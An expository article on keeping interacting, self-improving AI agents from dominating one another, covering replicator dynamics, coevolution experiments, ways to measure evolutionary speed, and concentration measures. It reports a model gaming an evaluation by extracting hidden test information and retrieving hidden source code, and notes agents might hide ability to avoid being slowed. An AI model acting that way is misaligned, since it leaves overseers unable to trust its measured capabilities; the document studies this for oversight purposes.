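# Balancing how fast interacting AI agents evolve, so that no single agent dominates

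## Agents that change while they interact

AI agents that learn as they interact may improve at different rates. If one improves faster than the others, users and other programs may send it more tasks, which may give it more experience to learn from. It may then come to dominate, meaning that it holds so large a share of the work or resources, or has so much influence over decisions, that the other agents no longer affect the outcome. Balancing the agents' evolution means keeping each agent's share or influence within stated bounds. The agents can keep changing and do not have to be equal.

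No established research programme has this name, so the relevant work comes from several fields. Evolutionary computing and game theory provide models of populations that change together, multi-agent learning provides experiments, control theory provides methods for keeping a changing quantity near a target, and recent proposals for economies of AI agents provide rules and institutions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from systems built for another purpose, usually better performance.

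### What counts as an evolving agent

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, typically by calling a large language model again and again and letting the model's output trigger tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, a survey of the field, write such an agent as a pair:

$$a_i = (m_i, h_i)$$

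Here $m_i$ is the model and $h_i$ is the harness, meaning the software around the model: its prompts, memory, tools, skills and workflow. The agent evolves when either part changes:

$$\Delta a_i \neq 0 \iff (\Delta m_i \neq 0) \ \text{or} \ (\Delta h_i \neq 0)$$

An agent with a frozen model therefore still evolves if it rewrites its own prompts and keeps the new version for the next run. *HarnessX* (2026) compares revising only an agent's harness with also training its model. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general-purpose assistants, success peaked at 37.4% with harness revision alone and reached 41.7% with both. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 49.0% and 54.0%. *HarnessX* calls this joint change of model and harness "co-evolution". By Zong and colleagues' definition, only one agent is evolving, because the model and harness belong to the same unit. Papers draw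 the boundary of an agent differently, so the number of evolving parties depends on the definition used.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, based on what drives the change. The updates must come from the agent's own experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and the agent must have some means of exploring or starting to learn by itself. A model that a company retrains each quarter on data its engineers have collected does not meet this test. The survey adds that evolution without any human intervention is still an aspiration. This helps somewhat with balancing, because whoever sets the schedule of an agent's updates can also slow its evolution.

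A group of agents also has a structure, which Zong and colleagues write as $\Pi$. It consists of the roles, the communication channels and the division of labour. A group can evolve through a change in $\Pi$ even if every agent stays the same. Often one component, the orchestrator, assigns work to the other agents, and it may also decide which of them receive updates. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that has to produce a financial report. It assigns one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to analyse the trends, and then it combines the results. Other groups have no central orchestrator. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides orchestration into centralised, distributed and hybrid forms.

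### Coevolution and mere interaction

Coevolution, as Zong and colleagues define it, requires that at least two units change, that they retain the changes, and that each one's changes put pressure on how the other changes next. Two agents that exchange messages for months without changing fail the first condition. Two agents that improve side by side on unrelated tasks fail the last. A learner that practises against frozen copies of itself also fails the last, because only one party is learning. Evolutionary computing has used a looser definition. Pagie and Mitchell call a search coevolutionary when a candidate's fitness depends on other evolving candidates rather than on a fixed evaluation function, so a single population whose members compete with one another qualifies.

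It is harder to show that agents put pressure on each other than to show that they both change. *RL-ADA* (2026) set a business dialogue agent against an opponent that also trained. The agent's win rate dropped at the third and fifth of five matches, each time after the opponent completed a round of training, and recovered when the agent retrained. This pattern would be expected if each were shaping the other, but it is only indicative, given just five matches and a spread of about 8 percentage points per match.

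*IB-RL* (2026) provides somewhat better evidence. It trained a sales agent and a customer agent together. The sales agent's reward rose from 0.30 to 0.32, fell to about 0.25 as the customer became harder to persuade, and then climbed past its starting level. The customer's reward also ended higher, at about 0.85 after a low of 0.63. In a separate negotiation task, two agents that had trained together reached agreement 97.4% of the time, compared with an average of 71.3% when each played a copy of itself. Each had adapted to the other's conventions, which is difficult to explain without mutual influence. Both also did well against partners they had never met, so their adaptation was not entirely specific to each other.

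Agents can also evolve together with their environment. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a shift towards environments that adjust their tasks and rules to the agents' current abilities. Zong and colleagues define "meta co-evolution", in which the update rule also changes in response to the system it governs. They found little work that fits the definition. If this approach matures, designers would no longer fix the pace of each agent's evolution in advance.

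### The replicator equation

The simplest mathematical description of one type gaining on another comes from evolutionary game theory. In words, a type's share of the population grows when the type does better than the population average and shrinks when it does worse, in proportion to the gap. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual form:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,[\,f_i(x) - \bar{f}(x)\,]$$

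The share of type $i$ is $x_i$, and $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that share changes. The fitness $f_i(x)$ is the type's expected payoff against the current mix of types, and $\bar{f}(x)$ is the average payoff. The factor $x_i$ in front represents growth by copying, since a type with more copies has more to multiply. It also means that a type whose share is zero stays at zero, because the equation cannot introduce new types.

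Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, solve an example with two types. Cooperators pay a cost of 0.5 to give the other player a benefit of 1, and defectors pay nothing. From time to time an individual compares its payoff with that of another individual picked at random, and is more likely to copy the other's strategy if the other is doing better. (One can think of users who each run one of two agents and sometimes switch after looking at a neighbour's results.) In a large population a defector earns 0.5 more than a cooperator whatever the mix. With the strength of selection that Traulsen and colleagues chose, the equation reduces to

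$$\dot{x} = 0.3\,x(1-x)$$

where $x$ is the share of defectors. Take one unit of time to be the period in which each individual gets, on average, one chance to switch. Starting from 10%, the defectors reach half the population after about 7.3 units, 90% after about 14.6 and 99% after about 22.6. Their advantage never grows, and they take over all the same. Meanwhile the average payoff falls from 0.95 to 0.5, on a scale that Traulsen and colleagues shifted upwards to avoid negative numbers. A type can win the whole population and leave everyone in it, itself included, with less than before.

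The two types can also coexist. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) notes that the two-type equation has up to three rest points: all of one type, all of the other, and possibly a mixture at which both types earn the same. Suppose type A earns $3-2x$ and type B earns $1+x$, with $x$ now the share of A. The payoffs are equal at $x = 2/3$. A earns more than B and grows when its share is below this point, and earns less and shrinks when its share is above it, so the population settles into a balance of two thirds A and one third B without anyone enforcing it.

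### When the population is a handful of agents

The replicator equation describes an infinite population, but real groups of AI agents may have only five members, so chance matters a great deal. In a group of five with one defector and the payoffs of the first example, the formula that Traulsen and colleagues give puts the probability that the defector takes over at about 63%. In the other 37% of cases the defector dies out by chance, although under the replicator equation it would always win. In a population of a thousand that starts with the same one-fifth share of defectors, there is practically no risk of the defectors dying out. Chance can also let a type with no advantage take over. In a group of five, a single individual of such a type does so one time in five.

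A small population can reverse the direction of change. Traulsen and colleagues simulated two populations playing matching pennies, a game in which each side's best choice changes with the other's. Individuals reproduced according to payoff, and their offspring replaced others at random. With the same payoffs, the populations moved towards an even mixture of types when they were above a critical size, but spiralled outwards towards the loss of one type when they were below it. *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics* (2025) finds that the link between this kind of process and the replicator equation is weaker than one might expect, even when the population is large.

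A more basic difficulty is that a handful of distinct agents are not copies of anything, so $x_i$ may not correspond to any headcount. One solution is to reinterpret the shares as the probabilities with which an agent chooses each of its actions. Sato and Crutchfield do this in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*. They start from individual agents that learn by trial and error and derive one set of replicator equations for each agent, with payoffs that depend on what the other agents are currently choosing. Two learners are enough, provided that they learn slowly compared with how often they interact. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a variant that sets a minimum probability for every strategy, so that no strategy disappears and the learner keeps exploring.

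The mathematics still holds under this reading, but it tracks what each agent does, not which agent holds the work or the money. To speak of dominance among five distinct agents, one has to define each agent's share separately, as a fraction of tasks, computing power or decisions, and then show that success increases that share. *Learning in Multiagent Systems* cautions that results from replicator dynamics do not carry over directly to multi-agent systems. The examples above also keep the payoff table fixed while the shares change, whereas an agent that rewrites its prompts or retrains its model changes the table.

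### From sorting networks to language-model agents

Computer scientists first used coevolution to remedy stagnation. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) searched for short sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps that put any list in order. The best known network for lists of 16 items needed 60 steps. Hillis bred populations of 65,536 networks for up to 5,000 generations, and the shortest he found needed 65. After the first few generations, almost all the networks passed most of the tests, so the tests did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

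Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population of "parasites" was a set of 10 to 20 test cases, and it earned points for every case that the network at the same spot on a grid failed to sort. When many networks shared a weakness, tests that exposed it spread. The best network now needed 61 steps, and the populations kept changing even after tens of thousands of generations. Hillis notes in passing that the two populations evolved at comparable rates. Both went through the same cycle of selection, mutation and recombination, so the design made their rates comparable and he didn't have to keep them that way.

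Zong and colleagues survey the later work. In 2014 generative adversarial networks paired a program that makes fake images with one that learns to detect them, and in 2017 researchers trained robot controllers against an adversary that pushed them off balance. In 2019 AlphaStar learned a strategy game through league training, which uses a population of opponents. Researchers then applied these methods to language models, first in word games and later in safety work, where an attacker invents prompts that get a model to break its rules and a defender learns to refuse them. The survey's examples from 2025 and 2026 include agents that share notes and skills through a common memory, and teams that rearrange their own roles when the record of their work shows that the roles fit poorly.

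In the studies they pooled, Zong and colleagues find that coevolution improved performance in most settings and that the gains shrank as training went on. The averaged curves exclude every run that showed no improvement, so they don't reliably show how often coevolution fails, or whether it fails because one side got too far ahead of the other.

### Where the balancing question stands

Most current systems couple only a few components, such as an attacker and a defender. Zong and colleagues expect larger systems in which agents, harnesses and environment all change at once. They foresee difficulty in deciding which components should change and in keeping the pressure between them productive "rather than unstable or dominated by one component". They suggest that meta co-evolution, in which the system makes these decisions itself, begins to address this difficulty. Leaving these decisions to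 the system seems risky. Zong and colleagues themselves warn that it may alter which behaviours it rewards and preserves, and they acknowledge in their survey's limitations section that they develop no concrete safeguards.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise a similar worry in work on AI safety. They want to prevent any agent, orchestrator or group of agents from amassing outsized power and computing resources, but acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) builds on their argument and proposes a separation of powers in agent economies. All three works state a problem or propose a remedy, but none tests a method for keeping evolving agents in balance. The survey also does not define "dominated" or give a way to measure how fast one component is pulling ahead of the others.

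## What evolutionary speed is and how it can be measured

To tell whether one agent is pulling ahead of the others, a monitor (any person or program that watches the population) has to measure how fast each agent is evolving. "Speed" can mean at least four things, and an agent can be fast in one sense and slow in another.

### Four meanings of speed

The *update rate* is the number of lasting changes to an agent's model or harness in a given time. It is the easiest of the four to measure, because the changes can be counted from a log of saved versions. *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (Yu and Yang, 2026) describes coding agents that can revise their own written guidance once per round, and a round takes 40 to 60 minutes.

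*Behavioural change* is how differently an agent acts after an update. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured it in Core War, a game in which small programs fight for control of a simulated computer. A language model wrote each new program, and the researchers described its behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written programs. The more the scores of two successive programs differ, the more the behaviour has changed. Counting edited lines would be a poor measure, since a small edit can reverse the outcome of a battle.

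The *rate of progress* is the gain in performance over time. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, define it as the increase in performance, measured against opponents from earlier generations, divided by the number of generations it took. In symbols,

$$r = \frac{P(\text{new version}) - P(\text{old version})}{\text{time between them}}$$

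where $P$ is the average score against the same set of opponents for both versions. The rate of progress equals the update rate multiplied by the average gain per update. An agent that gains a tenth of a point from each daily update therefore improves more slowly than one that gains five points from each monthly update.

The *copying rate* is how fast an agent produces copies of itself or new agents. The replicator equation describes this kind of speed. A popular agent with a frozen model and harness can have a high copying rate while its other three speeds are zero. In Yu and Yang's system, a revised agent joins the population alongside its parent, so each revision also adds a member.

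An agent can also change a lot without improving. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, evolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players. Each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move, and high scorers reproduced with random mutations. When one population favoured paper, the other shifted towards scissors, then the first shifted towards rock, and the cycle continued. The populations returned to where they had started after about 40 generations, so a run of 256 generations could fit about six cycles. Later players had no general advantage over their ancestors.

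In Core War, the behaviour of successive programs changed less from round to round, while the proportion of human-written programs they could beat or tie with kept rising. The slowdown arose partly because each new program had to defeat all its predecessors, so the latest opponent made up a smaller part of the challenge each time. A monitor that used behavioural change to measure progress would have understated progress in Core War and overstated it in the other experiment.

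### Why win rates mislead

An agent's win rate against its current rivals is the most readily available measure of its performance, but it depends on the rivals as well as the agent. If both improve equally, the win rate stays flat, just as it does if neither improves. If the agent stays the same while its rivals get worse, its win rate rises.

Simione and Nolfi's experiment shows how large the error can be. They evolved simulated predator robots to catch prey robots quickly, and prey to stay free for as long as possible. In each trial, the predator received a score between 0 and 1, higher for a faster catch, and the prey received 1 minus that score. Over 150,000 generations, the predators' average score against the current prey fell to about 0.25, even though the predators had improved considerably. The final predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, while predators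 from generation 10,000 scored only about 0.1 against the final prey. The predators' score against the current prey fell because the prey had improved faster.

### Testing present versions against past ones

Those comparisons are an example of historical cross-play, in which present versions of agents play saved versions of their rivals. Suppose agents A and B play a series of matches in January and another in June, and someone has kept the January versions. The table gives invented win rates for A under four possible histories.

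| What happened | January A v. January B | June A v. June B | June A v. January B | January A v. June B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither improved | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Both improved equally | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Only A improved | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| A stood still and B got worse | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |

An ordinary scoreboard has only the two columns in which both agents come from the same month. In those columns, the top two rows look identical, and so do the bottom two. The other columns distinguish them by letting us compare two versions of one agent against the same opponent. If both agents improved, June A beats January B 75% of the time, compared with 50% for January A. That is a gain of 25 percentage points in five months, or 5 points a month. If A did not change and B got worse, June A does no better against January B than January A did. We can measure B's change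 by having January A play both versions of B.

Researchers in coevolutionary robotics have used such tests since the 1990s. In 1995 Cliff and Miller, who were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, introduced a grid in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of every earlier generation. Steady progress appears as a smooth gradient, because older opponents are easier to beat, and regular cycling appears as diagonal stripes. Of the 22 published grids that Cartlidge and Bullock examined, 8 showed progress, 4 showed none and 10 had an irregular, tartan-like patchwork. None had regular stripes. Cartlidge and Bullock found that the tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling or from random drift, so the grid is more useful for confirming steady progress than for explaining why it is absent.

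Simione and Nolfi extended the test to later opponents as well as earlier ones. They repeated each experiment five times and compared robots from every 10,000th generation. With a plain algorithm, which evaluated every robot against every current opponent, robots did no better against ancient opponents than against recent ones, even after 150,000 generations. They also tried an algorithm that trained 10 robots at a time against 10 opponents, then tested them against all 80 and discarded those whose gains against the 10 did not carry over to the rest. In equally long runs with this filter, predators kept making measurable gains over past opponents until generation 130,000, and prey until generation 140,000.

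Progress against past opponents does not guarantee progress against new ones. Simione and Nolfi recount an earlier experiment in which robots trained against an archive of past champions. The robots became better at beating the archive, but they were less effective than robots trained without it. Kumar and colleagues found a similar gap in Core War when they evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written opponents. Together, the programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the opponents, but each program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. A monitor should therefore test agents against opponents they cannot train on. Zong and colleagues recommend combining historical cross-play with evaluators that the agents have not met. They also recommend removing one component at a time (component ablation) to see how much of a joint gain depends on it.

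Progress can also be uneven. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) compared four training methods in a predator-prey task. All four eventually produced robots that were better against opponents in general, but the methods differed widely in how fast the robots improved and how often they regressed. A speed measured over one short interval may therefore reflect only a temporary setback.

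The number of matches required also limits full cross-play. Two agents with ten saved versions each give 100 pairings, and five such agents give 1,000. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2011) describes robot duels in which a single comparison took 288 games, which made full cross-play impractical. The paper instead uses a dominance tournament, which keeps a short list of dominant strategies and adds a new champion only if it beats every strategy already on the list. This takes far fewer matches, and a population that only switches between old strategies adds nothing to the list. The length of the list shows how many advances occurred, but not how large they were.

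### Elo ratings and cycles

With many agents it is tempting to summarise all the results in one number per agent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, does this. If A has rating $R_A$ and B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score in a match is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91. After the match, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is A's actual score and $K$ sets the size of the step. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The average rating in a fixed group of agents therefore stays the same however much the whole group improves.

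Elo also assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails when agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If three such agents each win their favourable match-up 90% of the time, and every pair plays equally often, all three settle at the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning in matches that one agent wins 90% of the time.

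If a second copy of Scissors is added, Rock has two opponents it usually beats, and Paper has two that usually beat it. Rock's rating settles about 72 points above that of the Scissors agents, and Paper's about 72 points below. The formula now predicts that Rock will beat Paper about 70% of the time, but it actually wins 10% of the time. Rock appears to have improved only because Scissors was copied. In a population where agents multiply at different rates, an agent's Elo rating can therefore rise because another agent was copied, even if the agent itself hasn't improved.

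A table of results for every pair does not have this problem, and a monitor can search it for cycles. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three programs, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Training each program against its ten most recent predecessors, instead of only the last one, cut the number of cycles by 77%. The more cycles a population contains, the less we can learn about any member from a single rating.

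### Rating agents that work on the same task

Agents that cooperate on a task do not play matches, so they have no win rate to start from. Yu and Yang solved this by turning each round of work into a race. Their agents were copies of one coding system with different written guidance and skills. The agents had to redesign part of a neural network that trained on five examples at a time so that it would still work with ten.

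In each round, the system picked two agents and gave both the same eight earlier solutions and four examples of other agents, along with the same code. Each agent wrote a new solution and could also revise its own guidance. The system then scored the two solutions and updated the agents' Elo ratings according to which was better. Because both agents started from the same material, the result reflected what each had added, which Yu and Yang call the agent's marginal contribution. Agents with higher ratings were more likely to be picked again.

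Yu and Yang then tested whether a high rating means an agent is good in general. They took the top-rated agent from each finished run, froze it, and had it restart the search from scratch. One of the two frozen agents stalled at a worse result than either run with the original, unevolved agent. The other finished between those two runs. The full system, whose agents continued to evolve, did best and reached almost the same result in both runs.

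Yu and Yang think the frozen agents had adapted to the late stage of the search. The agents' notes support this, since the early guidance covered broad directions to explore, while the late guidance contained finer adjustments and retracted some of the earlier advice. The result could also be luck. Each run had 15 rounds of one race each, and new agents kept joining, so most ratings must have been based on very few results. Two runs per condition are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

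The Elo ratings have other limits as a measure of speed. They record which solution won but not by how much, and a revised agent inherits its parent's rating before it has raced. They also measure an agent's current standing rather than how fast it is improving. Measuring that rate would require racing an agent's old and new versions from the same starting material, which amounts to historical cross-play for cooperating agents.

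### How uncertain the readings are at the frontier

Even an agent tested by itself can be hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested with the same agent software. In one task it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another it retrieved hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

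| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or between four and five doublings. Discarding the attempts did not help, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

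The scoring rule also affects which agent appears to be in the lead. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, a score of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be well ahead of Opus 4.6. A rule that slowed down the leading agent could therefore pick a different agent depending on how the evaluator treated cheating. Cheating can also distort estimates of speed, because a new version of an agent that is no more capable than the old one but cheats more will seem to have improved wherever the evaluator fails to detect the cheating.

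### What a monitor can know in time

Speed is measured as the difference between two readings, so it contains the errors of both. Suppose an agent starts with a 50% win rate against a fixed opponent and improves by 2 percentage points a week. A win rate from 100 matches has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 7. If the monitor acts only on a difference of two standard errors, the agent must gain about 14 points first, which takes seven weeks. Halving that delay to three and a half weeks takes 400 matches per reading, four times as many.

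In the earlier example of the replicator equation, a type with a steady advantage took about 7.3 units of time to grow from 10% of the population to half. If users reconsidered their choice of agent weekly, that would be about seven weeks, which may be too long. Simione and Nolfi's tests were also slow to detect improvement. When predators were tested against the final prey, the tests detected an improvement between generations 30,000 and 80,000, but not between generations 40,000 and 80,000.

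If the monitor has access to the system's logs, it can count updates, copies and each agent's share of the work almost immediately. It can measure behavioural change by running a fixed set of tests after every update. Estimating performance takes longer, though there are shortcuts. Yu and Yang trained each candidate network for 2,000 steps during the search, instead of the 10,000 used for the final comparison, but scoring still typically took about 20 minutes of a 40- to 60-minute round. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from a program's code alone how many human-written opponents it would beat or tie with. Their best predictor accounted for 46% of the variation, which might be enough to decide which updates to test first but not to replace testing.

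A live monitor cannot test an agent against opponents that do not exist yet. Simione and Nolfi could test agents against later opponents only because their experiment had finished and they had saved every stage. As a partial substitute, a live monitor can use opponents from a separately evolved population. It may also be unable to tell whether an agent is doing its best, since an agent that expects to be slowed down for doing well has a reason to hide its ability.

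A balancing scheme that has to act quickly will therefore rely mainly on update rates and shares, and use performance estimates to correct its decisions later. It may slow the wrong agent, because a cap on updates restrains an agent just as much whether it is improving or only changing. A cap also does not stop an agent that no longer updates from spreading by copying.

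## When a faster agent comes to dominate

Whether an agent that improves faster than the others comes to dominate depends on how the group divides its work and rewards, and on how much the other agents can learn from the faster one.

### What an agent can dominate

An agent can dominate through a large share of the population (the fraction of running agents that are copies of it), of the work (the fraction of tasks it does) or of the resources (the fraction of computing power, money or data it controls). It can also dominate through influence, which is how much the group's result depends on what it does. If a company runs eight copies of a coding agent and two copies of a reviewing agent that can reject any change, the coding agent makes up 80% of the population and probably does most of the work, but the reviewer decides what reaches customers.

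Two simple measures work for the population, the work and the resources. If $s_i$ is the share of agent $i$, they are the largest share and the sum of the squared shares:

$$s_{\max} = \max_i s_i \qquad\qquad H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

Economists call $H$ the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. When $N$ agents have equal shares, $H$ is $1/N$, so $1/H$ gives an effective number of agents. Suppose one agent does half of the work. If a single rival does the other half, $H$ is 0.5, and if ten rivals do 5% each, it is 0.275. The largest share is 50% in both cases. A limit on the largest share is easier to state and enforce, while $H$ also shows whether the rest of the work is spread widely.

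An agent's size does not determine its influence, so influence needs a separate test. Suppose three agents vote by simple majority with weights of 49%, 49% and 2%. Any two can outvote the third, so the smallest has as much power as the others. If the weights change to 51%, 47% and 2%, the first agent decides every vote. One can measure influence directly by removing or altering an agent's contribution and checking how often the result changes.

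### Stable populations can be lopsided

A population can be stable without being balanced. De Wilde and Briscoe (2009), in *Digital Ecosystems*, simulated a network in which agents represent software services offered by small firms. When a user requests an application, a population of candidate combinations of services evolves, and the combinations closest to the request reproduce most. De Wilde and Briscoe call the population stable if the probability of finding it in each possible state stops changing and some states remain likelier than others. They measure how far it falls short of settling by

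$$d = -\sum_X p_X \log_N p_X$$

where $p_X$ is the long-run probability of state $X$ and $N$ is the number of possible states. This degree of instability is 0 if the population always ends up in the same state, and it approaches 1 as all states become equally likely.

In 10,000 runs, the population always contained the best possible combination after generation 482, and the degree of instability at generation 1,000 was zero. De Wilde and Briscoe calculated instability by grouping states by their fittest member, so a population with one copy of the best combination counted as being in the same state as one made up almost entirely of copies. A score of zero therefore doesn't measure how much of the population the best combination made up. Selection did push the populations towards uniformity. Mature populations consisted of identical or very similar combinations, and only mutation kept them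 from becoming completely uniform.

A stable population may not have found a good solution either. When De Wilde and Briscoe switched mutation off, the population settled on an inferior solution, again with no measured instability. Conversely, three agents whose shares keep rotating between 20% and 45% are balanced under a limit of 50%, although the population never settles. De Wilde and Briscoe present their definition of stability as the start of a method for controlling such systems (*Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems*, 2011), but a controller designed only for this kind of stability could achieve it by letting one agent take over.

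### The argument from speed to dominance

The argument that a faster agent will come to dominate rests on three premises. The first is that gains compound, so a steady difference in the rate of progress keeps widening the gap in ability. The second is that more capable agents get more of the work. The third is that rivals cannot copy what the leader has learned.

In a hypothetical example, agents A, B and C start with equal ability and improve by 3%, 2% and 1% a round. Each receives work in proportion to its ability.

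| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 50 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 0.38 |
| 100 | 66% | 25% | 9% | 0.50 |
| 200 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.76 |

After 100 rounds, A is about 19 times as able as at the start, B about 7 times and C just under 3 times. The effective number of agents has fallen from three to two. A does 90% of the work after about 235 rounds and 99% after about 470. The agents' shares of the work follow the replicator equation almost exactly, with each agent's growth rate as its fitness.

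When A begins to dominate depends on how the shares are used. If votes are weighted by share, A can decide alone under a simple majority from round 50. Under a two-thirds rule, it still needs another agent's vote at round 100.

The example keeps each agent's rate of progress fixed. If agents learn from the work they do, a larger share also makes an agent faster. Suppose three agents learn equally well, and each improves every round by 6% times its share of the work, which is 2% under an even split. If one starts with 34% of the work and the others with 33%, a lead that could be luck, it takes roughly 160 rounds to reach half of the work but only about 70 more to reach 90%.

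Changing one premise at a time in the original example shows how much each contributes.

| Assumption | Shares of A, B and C after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| All three premises hold | 66%, 25%, 9% |
| Gains add up but do not compound | 44%, 33%, 22% |
| Work goes in proportion to the square of ability | 86%, 12%, 2% |
| Work is split evenly whatever the ability | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| B and C each close 5% of their gap to A every round | 39%, 33%, 28% |

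If the gains add up rather than compound, A's share never exceeds half. With copying, the shares stop changing once the slower agents' gains from imitation offset their lower speed. All three then improve by 3% a round, so a monitor that measured only rates of progress would show no difference between them, even though A does all the original work.

### Whether gains keep compounding

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how long agents keep improving. In the study, language-model agents wrote programs for six tasks and revised them over four rounds. Four tasks were the games Gomoku (five in a row), Texas Hold'em poker, chess and bridge. The other two, writing fast algorithms (OIBench) and speeding up existing software (SWE-Perf), had objective scores. After each round, every agent received the results, the logs and the other agents' code.

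In the games, Fu and colleagues scored each program by its average win rate against every agent's programs from all rounds, a form of historical cross-play. They then fitted a straight line to each agent's four scores and used the slope as the agent's rate of progress.

An agent's starting ability was only weakly related to its rate of progress. The agent built on Claude 4 won 90% of its chess matches in the first round, but its score then fell by about 6 percentage points a round. In Gomoku, the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a win rate of 25% and gained about 16 points a round, while the one built on Qwen3 started at 85% and lost about 20. Scores also rose and fell from round to round as agents replaced good strategies with worse ones, so no agent showed the steady percentage gains of the worked example.

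Fu and colleagues extended the Gomoku and OIBench experiments to seven rounds. Most of the improvement came before the fourth round, after which most agents levelled off and changed rank less often. This is evidence against runaway growth, but the leaders stayed ahead. The scores may exaggerate the levelling off, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% even if the program keeps improving. The experiment used models from 2025, so newer agents may take longer to level off.

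### When the slower party gets more

The second premise assumes that someone, perhaps a user or an orchestrator, gives work to the most capable agent. Agents may instead have to agree on how to split the proceeds of a joint task, and in that case a faster agent can end up with less.

Biologists have studied this question in species that depend on each other, such as ants that protect caterpillars in return for food. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) found that the slower-evolving species in these partnerships is likely to get a disproportionate share of the benefits. The name marks a contrast with the "Red Queen" theory, which holds that coevolution favours rapid evolution.

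A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose agents from two populations meet in pairs to do jobs worth 3, and each agent either demands 2 or accepts 1. If one demands and the other accepts, they get 2 and 1. If both demand, they make no deal and neither gets anything. If both accept, each gets 1. An agent earns more on average by demanding when fewer than half of the agents on the other side demand, and by accepting when more than half do.

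The population that adapts faster loses if most agents on both sides start out demanding 2, and wins if most start out accepting 1. Suppose 60% of the agents on each side demand 2 at the start. Agents on both sides then do better by accepting 1, and the share demanding 2 falls below half first in the faster population. From then on, agents in the slower population do better by demanding 2, so more of them do, and they end up with 2 per job. If only 40% on each side demand 2 at the start, agents on both sides do better by demanding. The share demanding 2 rises above half first in the faster population, and the slower one has to accept 1.

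Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) gives a reason to expect both sides to start out selfish. A species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous, so most of its members will come from places where it is selfish. When such members of both species meet, both are selfish, which favours the slower-evolving species. Lachmann compares the effect to bargaining, where being unable to make concessions can help. An agent that cannot revise its terms quickly is in a similar position.

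*Extortion at unequal speeds.* Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found a more extreme case. In their game each player can pay 1 to give the other player 3, and the same two players meet again and again. If both always help, each earns 2 a round, and if neither helps, both earn nothing. An extortion strategy guarantees its user a fixed multiple $\chi$ of whatever the partner earns:

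$$P_{\text{extortioner}} = \chi \, P_{\text{partner}}, \qquad \chi > 1$$

For $\chi = 2$, one such strategy is to help with probability 5/7 if the partner helped in the previous round, and never otherwise. Against a partner that always helps, the extortioner earns $3 - 5/7$, or about 2.29 a round, and the partner earns $3 \times 5/7 - 1$, or about 1.14. The partner can punish the extortioner by refusing to help, but then it earns nothing, so its best response is to keep helping.

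Once its partner always helps, the extortioner would earn even more by never helping, but the partner would then learn to stop helping too. Extortion therefore lasts only if the extortioner is slow to change. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with its own group of 25 symbionts (organisms that live inside a host), and all of them always helped at the start. When the two species evolved at the same speed, both stopped helping and neither could extort the other. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, they gained at first by ceasing to help. The hosts then learned to extort them and ended up with more than 90% of the surplus.

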